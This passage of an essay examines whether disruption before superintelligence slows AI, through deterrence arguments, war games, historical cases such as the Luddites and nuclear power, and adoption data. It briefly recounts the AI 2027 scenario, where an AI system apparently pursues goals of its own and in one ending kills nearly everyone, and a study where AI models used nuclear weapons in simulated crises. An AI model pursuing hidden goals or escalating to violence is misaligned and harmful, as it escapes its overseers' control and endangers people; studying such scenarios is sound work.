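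Weaker AI could change these odds in either direction. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has autonomously found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. A spy agency could use the same ability to break in. thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, expects both cyberattacks and human sabotage to become harder as AI does more of the work and the error checking. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI companies became very resistant to hacking, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. To avoid this, security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign governments, and a moderately capable AI system could upset that balance years before superintelligence.

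Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. thezvi argues that it requires everyone to take superintelligence seriously, know that at least one rival does too, and expect that rival to risk a war over it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks, so they need little persuading. But launching an attack is not routine, and politicians would make that decision.

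Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assigns probabilities to the argument, assuming that the United States leads. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it attacks American AI projects, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down after an attack. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months.

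By his own definitions, the chance of a delay should be higher. His second step requires the attacks to set American AI back by at least six months, so the first two steps alone give a 42% chance of such a delay, whether or not the United States backs down. These probabilities are one researcher's guesses, and he treats steps that probably influence each other as largely independent. Still, they imply a substantial chance that rivalry delays superintelligence, even though he thinks MAIM will probably not come about.

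Other strategists want to reduce what a state gains by reaching superintelligence first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient enough that a rival would gain less by reaching AGI first. In the worked example, this would raise the rival's payoff from 0 and lower the leader's from 10, so there would be less reason to race or attack.

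### Intelligence Rising

Payoff tables assume that states know what they want and act as one, whereas war games let people disagree, misunderstand each other and change their minds. The best-known game about AI is Intelligence Rising. Its developers drew their conclusions from 43 games run over four years.

Typically, four teams each play a government or a technology company, such as the United States, China, Google or Baidu. They compete for researchers, computing power and data as AI advances, and also make policy and negotiate with one another. The game puts them in something close to a race towards advanced AI.

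Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which the companies generally ended up racing each other. They emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", the game's term for systems that would remake society. Disruptions to chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it and made the world less stable. Companies and the US government often clashed over autonomous weapons but reached agreements by trading policy or resources.

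The developers concluded that AI can be dramatically destabilising before it is radically transformative. This contradicts the first half of the assumption, that weaker AI won't destabilise society. Some of the early troubles that Axios mentions, such as misinformation and bias, would not by themselves count as destabilisation, but the military attacks clearly would. However, the attacks were mostly a reaction to what the leading team was about to deploy, so they are stronger evidence for the claim that fear of very powerful AI can change the path than for the claim that damage from weaker systems can.

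The same pattern appeared in other exercises. MIRI reports that in tabletop games, including one based on the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both kept making progress, but more slowly. The essay describes no game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though MIRI notes that the sample is small.

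### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and focus on one government. Rich Girven, who works on them, says RAND ran 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine crisis scenarios. Players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which implies about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations.

The players act as senior officials on the US National Security Council. A simulated national security adviser leads the meeting, staff present possible responses, and the group recommends one to the president. RAND ran one scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another, Two Moonshots. Each scenario is meant to be both an acute crisis for American security or the economy and a sign that transformative AI is coming.

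This design works well for finding out what officials would want to know and which powers they would lack. It can't show how likely such a crisis is, because every session starts with one. Each session also ends with a recommendation, which leaves out much of what determines the path to superintelligence. If the group recommends a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre, for example, nobody plays the Chinese leaders who would have to decide how to respond.

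In other experiments, AI models make the decisions themselves. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises, including one between two copies of Claude, both with a record of carrying out their threats. They used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended by the seventh. The paper concludes that credible threats can encourage aggression as well as restrain it, which would count against MAIM. However, two copies of GPT-5.2 were rated just as credible, and although they used nuclear weapons on the sixth turn, their game lasted 40 turns. Credibility alone therefore can't explain why the first game ended so quickly, and neither result is a good guide to how human leaders would behave.

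### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a detailed story about the near future that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It includes a good deal of disruption before superintelligence. By late 2026, AI has thrown the job market for junior programmers into turmoil, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. In early 2027, China steals the leading American company's best model. The US president orders cyberattacks in return, but they do little damage because China has isolated its main data centres. Both countries also move military forces around Taiwan.

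Later that year, someone leaks evidence that the company's newest system may be pursuing goals of its own. The leak causes a public outcry, and the government gives its officials a role in overseeing the company. The story has two endings. In one, the overseers let the race continue, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down, bring in outside researchers and rebuild the system so that people can understand its reasoning.

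Superintelligence arrives by 2028 in both of the scenario's endings. The disruption delays it by only a few months, but greatly affects whether people survive and who holds power.

When AI 2027 appeared, 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AGI, but he thought there was about an even chance that it would take until 2028 or longer. In late 2025 he said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the story and gave a date around 2030. By 2026 he again thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 was more likely than not. A later date would make the story's politics less plausible, because protesters, legislators and rival governments would have years rather than months to act.

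### How designers shape the results

A good exercise can expose interactions that separate forecasts miss. An economist might study a chip shortage and a military analyst might study Taiwan, but a player in Intelligence Rising has to deal with both in the same turn. Exercises can also show that informed people find a decision reasonable. If experienced players choose to bomb a data centre in the game after an hour's discussion, it is harder to dismiss the idea that a real government would.

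War games can't provide probabilities for real events. If governments attacked the leading project in 10 of 43 games, for example, that would not mean a 23% chance of an attack in the real world. The players aren't a random sample of leaders, their mistakes don't kill anyone, and all the games share the same rules. Running another thousand games wouldn't solve this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of what happens in the game.

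Some of the most striking results may come partly from the games' rules. Intelligence Rising starts in conditions close to a race, so it is only weak evidence that a race would develop from other starting points. Its developers also want to teach players about catastrophic risks, which may influence the crises they include. Their findings rest on the facilitators' experience of running the games, and facilitators may remember a missile strike better than an uneventful negotiation.

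The finding that sabotage slows AI but never stops it is especially sensitive to a game's rules. For example, if a successful cyberattack delayed a project by three months and players could attack only once a year, even the most skilled players could not stop the project, because the designer had already ruled that out. Games and written scenarios can also influence each other. *AI 2027* drew on tabletop exercises to develop its story, and people now play a game based on it, so agreement between the scenario and these games is not independent confirmation.

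Designers could test how much their assumptions matter by running the same game with different rules. In one set of groups, sabotage might delay its target by three months, and in another by two years. If governments attacked and negotiated in much the same way in both versions, their behaviour would be a more reliable finding than the date anyone reached superintelligence.

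## Evidence from earlier technologies

Workers, voters, scientists and governments had real reactions to earlier technologies, and the outcomes are known, whereas war games depend on invented rules. The most useful cases are technologies that disrupted society or frightened people into acting in advance. In each case, the question is whether the disruption or early action changed how people developed the technology or its successors.

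### Machine-breaking

In March 1811, raiders broke into a knitting manufacturer's shop in Arnold, near Nottingham, and smashed the knitting frames. They and their imitators called themselves Luddites, after a fictitious leader, Ned Ludd. Djangi (2025) points out in *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* that they were skilled workers and not simply enemies of technology. According to an account from Murray State University, the knitters negotiated publicly with their employers that December, partly through the local newspapers. They wanted their old wages, piece rates and frame rents back. The talks failed, and the attacks continued into the spring of 1812.

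The government took about a year to respond in full. It sent 12,000 troops, more than it then had fighting Napoleon in continental Europe, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*. Parliament introduced the death penalty for machine-breaking in 1812, and the authorities hanged 60 to 70 alleged Luddites. The main wave of attacks was over by that December, which EBSCO attributes partly to the crackdown and partly to a better economy.

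Only the manufacturers and Parliament could have stopped the machines, and neither wanted to. Britain had roughly 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 55,000 by 1829. In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm still objects to calling the Luddites' attacks pointless, and treats them largely as a means of pressuring employers when workers had few others. On that view, the Luddites could sometimes win better pay even though they had no effect on the technology.

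Machine-breakers had more lasting success in France than in Britain. In the summer of 1789, crowds destroyed machines in Paris, Normandy and several other regions. Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France* argues that these attacks permanently changed relations between workers, employers and the state, as well as French industry. The most likely reason is that Britain's government could send in the army, while France's was collapsing.

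England's largest wave of unrest, the Swing Riots, came later, over threshing machines, which separated grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a machine and 13.6% in those without.

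That comparison alone doesn't prove that machines caused riots, since farmers with rebellious workers might have avoided buying them. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to isolate the machines' effect. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and wheat grew badly in heavy clay, so soil affected where farmers bought machines but was unrelated to how rebellious their workers were. Parishes with lighter soil had no more unrest than others before 1830 and much more afterwards. Each recorded machine that farmers bought because of the soil led to about 6.5 extra riots. The effect of a single machine was probably smaller, because the records came from advertisements and missed most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertised one.

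Caprettini and Voth also found, more tentatively, that machines had about a third as much effect on unrest in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. If AI replaced office workers in every city at once, they would have fewer places to find new jobs.

The riots came 44 years after the machine's invention and about 20 years after farmers began buying it in large numbers. Army units put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. An earlier draft of the study also found that, among parishes within 35 km of an attack on a threshing machine, those at an average distance from the riots adopted 42% more labour-saving machinery over the next two decades than those that had experienced them. The published version omits this result, so the finding deserves less weight, but it suggests that violence could delay the adoption of machinery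 locally for years. The riots didn't stop the technology, and English farmers were threshing with steam by the 1850s.

The unrest had more effect on politics. It helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote but did not address threshing machines.

### Nuclear accidents and nuclear costs

The number of reactors ordered in the United States doesn't fit well with the claim that public fear stopped nuclear power, which is the usual example of fear stopping a technology. The totals come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, which lists every reactor that American utilities and government agencies ordered. The best-known accidents were the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 and the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986.

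| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1974 | 143 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–1985 | 0 | 62 |
| 1986–2003 | 0 | 9 |

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 can't have caused the collapse in reactor orders, which fell from 42 in 1973 to four in 1975. Utilities had also cancelled 53 reactors before 1979. The accident may have led to some of the later cancellations and helped prevent a recovery.

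The main rival explanation is cost. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* notes that a government report described rising costs as early as March 1968. According to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?*, construction costs rose by 190% among the 48 American reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Demand for electricity also weakened after the energy price shocks of the 1970s, so utilities needed fewer new plants of any kind.

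But opposition can itself raise costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* compares the United States with France. American plants took 40 to 60 months to build in the 1960s and routinely 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s. France built one series of reactors in 65 to 90 months each, with only modest cost increases, so long delays weren't inherent to the technology.

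Many cost studies use "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as though each plant were built in a single night. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) criticises this practice. The omission matters here because delay is one of the main ways protesters and regulators can make a plant more expensive. At 10% annual interest, $1 billion of evenly spread construction spending grows to about $1.3 billion if the work takes five years and $2.1 billion if it takes fourteen, but the overnight cost is $1 billion in both cases.

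Chernobyl had clearer political effects. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares 34 countries and finds that the number of operating reactors grew much more slowly after the accident, especially in democracies. However, reactors take so long to build that most of those that opened in the late 1980s had been decided on many years earlier. The number in the United States rose from 101 at the end of 1986 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished old projects.

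The evidence on Congress is more convincing about how the Chernobyl accident mattered. Before it, politicians who received more money from fossil fuel companies were not more likely to vote against nuclear power. Afterwards they were, and the companies also gave more. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. The accident helped opponents who already had money, organisation and a reason to want nuclear power to fail. AI has opponents too, but an accident would help them less if the AI industry could outspend them.

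Italy responded fastest to Chernobyl. A 1987 referendum, held about 18 months after the accident, led it to close its existing plants and ban new ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). But the vote applied only to Italy, and nuclear power survived elsewhere. Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026) reports that China operates 61 reactors and is building nearly 40 more. The European Commission's president now calls Europe's retreat from nuclear power a strategic mistake, and American officials want more nuclear power, partly to run AI.

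### A pause by biologists

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment because colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread. Other scientists raised similar worries at a conference in 1973. In July 1974, although the technique hadn't hurt anyone, Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to suspend the types of experiment that seemed most dangerous.

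Researchers apparently complied. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment, and not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later when the feared harms had not appeared. By 1982 American doctors could prescribe insulin made by engineered bacteria.

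Researchers took about a year to respond after the 1973 conference, and their pause lasted about seven months. Their response changed the safety conditions of the research and delayed some of it, but had little effect on where the field ended up. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that researchers can agree on precautions than that they can give up a technology.

Conditions were also unusually favourable. Fairly few laboratories did the work, they published in the same journals and relied on a few funders, and no company was yet selling a product. However, the agreement didn't bind anyone working in secret. In the same period the Soviet Union was breaching a treaty it had signed in 1972 by building up a biological weapons programme that would later use genetic engineering.

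### War and the bomb

The Second World War greatly accelerated the development of nuclear weapons, although nuclear physics had not caused the war. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might use this discovery to build a bomb. For two years the US government did little more than fund small research projects. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The US Army took over the work in 1942 under the Manhattan Project and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak.

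The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Roosevelt could have stopped it at any time, but work continued after the Allies had good evidence, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the original reason for the work had gone. A government that takes over AI research out of fear of a rival may likewise keep going after learning that the rival is far behind.

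The events that followed bear more directly on whether a disruptive technology affects its successors. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible, and his scientists tested one in August 1949. Five months after that test, President Truman announced that the United States would pursue the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, although his main scientific advisory committee had recommended against it. The first full test followed in November 1952.

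In both countries, the shock of one weapon sped up work on the next. The United States tried to slow this work in 1946 by proposing international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused. *Why do we need social singularity?* links the bomb's success to the rise of the military–industrial complex, in which governments and companies spent heavily on any science with military potential.

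### How AI compares

Advanced AI has something in common with each of these technologies.

| Technology | Who developed or used it | Military value | Visible harm | Could outsiders detect the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile and threshing machines | Many manufacturers and farmers | Little | Lost wages | Easily |
| Nuclear power | A few suppliers, many utilities | Mostly indirect | Rare, frightening accidents | Easily |
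| Recombinant DNA | A fairly small number of laboratories | Potentially high | None at the time | Only if scientists published |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments | Very high | Two destroyed cities | Tests easily, early work with difficulty |
| Advanced AI | A few leading companies | High | Varies by use | Large data centres easily, their purpose with difficulty |

AI is easier to stop than threshing machines were because it is concentrated in a few companies, which a government could shut down much more easily than it could search every farm. But a government that wants to go faster, as Roosevelt and Stalin did, would have the same control over those companies.

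Military value seems to have had the most influence on whether disruption slowed a technology or sped it up. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons make a fairly direct comparison because they rely on the same physics. The United States ordered no reactors in the 1980s but kept building warheads. If leaders come to see advanced AI mainly as a weapon, an alarming demonstration by a rival will probably speed up its development. An accident at home with no obvious military lesson is more likely to slow or stop development, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power in Italy.

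Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on reactors. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* observes that nobody can build a nuclear plant in the United States without others noticing, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. The essay adds that most of the risk from nuclear power grows with the number of plants, so building half as many roughly halves that risk. If a single superintelligent system could endanger everyone, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would not be good enough.

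AI Impacts also finds that limits on using a technology tend to hold back its development. Engineers normally learn to build things more cheaply by building more of them, and that learning slowed when countries stopped ordering nuclear reactors. AI companies might avoid this slowdown because they can improve a system without selling it.

Earlier technologies also advanced much more slowly. In England, the riots came two decades after threshing machines began to spread faster, and neither a threshing machine nor a reactor could help invent its successor. The quickest political responses in these cases would still matter on a short timetable. If superintelligence came 18 months after AI took over AI research, as Chan and colleagues' estimates imply, a decision as fast as Truman's would leave 13 months to act on it. A referendum as fast as Italy's would happen at about the time superintelligence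 arrived.

### Choosing the cases

Anyone can find a historical case to support almost any view of AI. People who think resistance is useless cite the Luddites. An opinion article in The Guardian argues that no technology, including AGI, is inevitable, and points to times when humanity held valuable technologies back. The four main episodes here differ in outcome partly because they were selected to differ, so they can't be used to estimate how often disruption changes a technology's path.

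*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that people underestimate how often societies hold back because they remember the weapons that exist and forget the ones that nobody built. Larger collections of cases help to correct this bias. His examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In a comment on a related forum post, Maas put his list at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed proper study.

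The opposite mistake is to count every abandoned technology as an example of restraint. Maas includes the early electric car, which he thinks lost to petrol cars because buyers considered petrol more masculine. But batteries of the time were heavy and gave a short range, which could explain much of the decline. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to untangle, and that people sometimes abandoned a technology because they thought it wouldn't work or would cost too much.

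The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter definition. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, it looks for cases where people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its first investigations covered nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Challenge trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but medical ethics boards rarely allow them. Regulators have little reason to take such risks, since people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

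Opponents of challenge trials often cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and opponents of nuclear power cite the 2011 Fukushima disaster. AI Impacts isn't sure whether such events caused the opposition or just gave it memorable examples. The group's biggest doubt is whether those who could have pursued these technologies had much to gain from doing so. Geoengineering could be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but no company could capture most of that value. AI companies expect to capture much of the value they create, so they have a stronger reason to resist limits.

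Maas likewise thinks that several conditions that helped people abandon earlier technologies are weak or missing for AI. A technology has been easier to abandon when it needed long and uncertain effort with nothing to sell along the way, when it belonged to a single institution, or when the public disliked it. AI companies sell each generation of their systems, and several developers are competing. The public may dislike AI more now than when Maas wrote, nearly four months before ChatGPT was released.

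Neither collection can show how likely delay or restraint is, because both gather only cases of one or the other. Restraint would be normal if Maas's 160 candidates came from 200 technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue, but would occur less than 1% of the time if they came from 20,000. Many of the cases also have nothing to do with disruption. Weavers, for example, went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it.

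A better study would select technologies by the disruption they caused, before looking at what happened to their development. It might take every technology that put at least a tenth of the workers in some trade out of work within ten years, or that killed at least a hundred people in a single accident, and then record whether development stopped, slowed, sped up or continued as before. Two candidates that few people cite in arguments about AI are container shipping, which replaced many dockworkers, and large dams, some of which have killed thousands of people when they failed.

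## Measurements of how fast AI spreads through the economy

English farmers took more than twenty years to start buying threshing machines in large numbers. If businesses are as slow to adopt AI, the economy may change little for years, however capable the best systems become. Surveys and economic data now give a rough idea of how fast AI is spreading.

### The normal-technology view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and that will spread much as earlier tools did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They reject fast takeoff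 and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides a technology's progress into four stages. In the first, invention, researchers develop new methods, such as large language models. In the second, innovation, companies turn those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt to them. A better model speeds up the first stage but may do little to speed up the last. For example, one company might train a model that can read contracts, and another might build it into software for law firms. A few lawyers would try it, but firms would still have to rethink how they train junior staff and bill for their work, and courts would have to decide who pays for the software's mistakes.

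In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why slow adoption would give society time to respond. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so companies, regulators and users all have chances to intervene after a system is built. Many of the limits on AI's power are also outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a medical AI doesn't gain legal permission to prescribe drugs by becoming more intelligent.

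Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, predict slow effects even from rapidly improving AI. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them took the release as support for this view, but Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was a misunderstanding. By the same reasoning, AI's breakthroughs in mathematics in 2026 don't refute the view. It also follows that slow effects are very weak evidence of how close anyone is to superintelligence.

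The forum post *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't show that AI resembles past technologies. This objection seems right.

### What happened with electricity

Around 1900, roughly 16 years after a factory first used an electric motor, steam engines still supplied about 80% of the mechanical power in American factories. Electricity's share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

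One reason for the delay was that electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, as large regional power stations replaced generators at individual plants. The other was that factory owners already had buildings that worked. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners kept the old shafting and attached electric motors to sections of it.

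The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, but it grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. An office worker who pastes text into a chatbot but otherwise works as before may be doing the equivalent of attaching a motor to the old shafting.

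The comparison with electricity supports slow diffusion, but it also includes a fairly sudden change. After decades of modest results, the gains arrived within ten years in almost every branch of manufacturing. Changes in the labour market contributed too. Mass immigration from Europe ended and real hourly wages in industry rose by 50–70% in about a decade, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. A similar shock could shorten the slow phase for AI. Most businesses also don't need a new building before they can use AI.

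Narayanan and Kapoor accept that software companies can now deliver a new ability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, and that this probably makes diffusion slightly faster. But they insist that having access to a tool is different from using it well. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically. People had been slow to change their habits, but the company increased use by making the change for them.

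### The position in late 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with people who treat today's professions and institutions as fixed and expect technology to fit around them.

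Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether trials could become faster and more efficient, perhaps with more testing on computers, which many sceptics don't go on to ask. They have founded a nonprofit to study such bottlenecks.

If reforms like these succeed, AI will spread faster than it otherwise would. So some of the delay they forecast comes from obstacles they hope to remove, though they also want institutions to become better at absorbing the change. Either way, they expect society to change as AI advances.

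### Use, profits and output

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily.

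One survey counts firms and the other counts workers. Suppose a town has ten firms, one with 91 employees and nine with one each. If only the largest firm uses AI, adoption is 10% among firms and could be 91% among workers. Gallup's broader figure also includes very light use, such as asking a chatbot to reword an email every few months.

Time spent using AI is a better guide to how much it has changed people's jobs than the number of users. In his World Bank conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cites an earlier finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that this use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week averaged over all workers. The measure is becoming less useful, though, because an AI agent can now work for hours after a person spends two minutes giving it instructions.

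Profits have changed less than use has. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same as before. That figure is low, given that it includes companies reporting even a tiny effect. But AI can change how people work without changing profits. If every law firm drafts documents twice as fast, competition may force them all to cut their fees, or they may just send each other longer documents. Narayanan and Kapoor think legal services are among the fields where competition turns AI's productivity gains into an arms race of little value to society.

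National statistics show small effects so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. It attributes the recent improvement in American productivity mainly to factors that predate generative AI. Most of the analysis dates from June 2026 or earlier, so it covers little use of the systems released that autumn.

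Spending on building AI has had a clearer effect on the economy than the use of AI has. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses a Federal Reserve model of the American economy to simulate what would have happened without the data centre boom. It estimates that construction and equipment have raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment goes on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman sees some signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the estimate.

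He stresses that this result comes from one model, but it suggests that AI can affect the economy through financial markets before many businesses have learned to use it. If the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, the model's effect would be roughly the same in reverse, only faster. Losing 0.6% of GDP would hurt, but American output fell by about 4% in the 2007–2009 recession without overturning the country's political or economic order.

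### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 path. This estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that a former US commerce secretary co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises the report's results.

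White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report finds that employers are mostly declining to hire new workers rather than laying people off.

This doesn't establish that AI is responsible. The researchers calculated the figure of 33.4 million jobs by extending a trend, so the gap includes the effects of everything that has pushed employment off that trend since 2019. They themselves name higher interest rates and the end of a huge wave of pandemic hiring as other factors. A software company that hired 1,000 extra people in 2021, and later shrank by not replacing those who left, would add to the gap even if it had never used AI.

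The timing also makes AI a more plausible cause of the later decline than of its start in April 2023. ChatGPT had been released only five months earlier, and few companies could have reorganised around it by then.

The report has better evidence on entry-level work, because it compares industries. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the wider economy hardly changed. This would be expected if AI were doing beginners' tasks, but it could also happen without AI, because technology companies, which are heavy users of AI, also hired heavily during the pandemic and benefited from cheap borrowing.

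AI could reduce hiring without doing anybody's work. Furman expects the extra demand from the AI boom to push up interest rates, which makes it more expensive for other businesses to expand. Executives may also freeze recruitment because they expect AI to do the work soon. Jobs lost in these ways could return if interest rates fell or executives realized that their forecast was wrong.

A more convincing study would follow individual companies before and after they adopted AI. If a company stopped hiring junior analysts shortly after giving its staff an AI that does analysis, but kept hiring junior salespeople as usual, interest rates would be a poor explanation for the change. Carollo and colleagues consider AI's effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed so far.

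Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, that would be about 1% of American jobs. The loss would be serious for young graduates but far too small to destabilise society. It is also harder to campaign over jobs that were never advertised than over a factory closure.

### Where programmers' gains go

Programmers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, so their experience may indicate what will happen elsewhere. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting, doubled.

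Developers under such an order might split their work into smaller pieces or propose changes nobody needs. The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that the developers weren't just producing faulty code, but teams rarely reverse a change merely because it is useless.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Much of the gain was therefore lost before release, and more of it between release and the customer.

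Amdahl's law can account for a gap of this size, because AI speeds up only one part of the work. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is planning, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, each release takes about 77% as long, and the team can produce about 30% more releases. The 36% is an assumed share, chosen to make the two results consistent. This calculation treats 180% as typical, although it is the top of the range.

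In this example, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. For a larger increase, AI would have to take over some of the planning, reviewing and testing, or the company would have to skip some of that work. The additional software also needs users. If ten companies release similar calendar apps, most people will still want only one.

These results fit the normal-technology view well, though they come from early in the process. A factory owner who had just attached an electric motor to the old shafting would also have seen disappointing gains. Companies willing to accept the risk could remove one bottleneck within months by letting AI review AI-written code.

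### The case for sudden spread

AI could spread much faster once it becomes cheap. Genewein and colleagues call this prospect "cognitive industrialization", in which at least the mental work that today's AI can do becomes a standard commodity sold by many suppliers. This wouldn't require further breakthroughs in AI capabilities.

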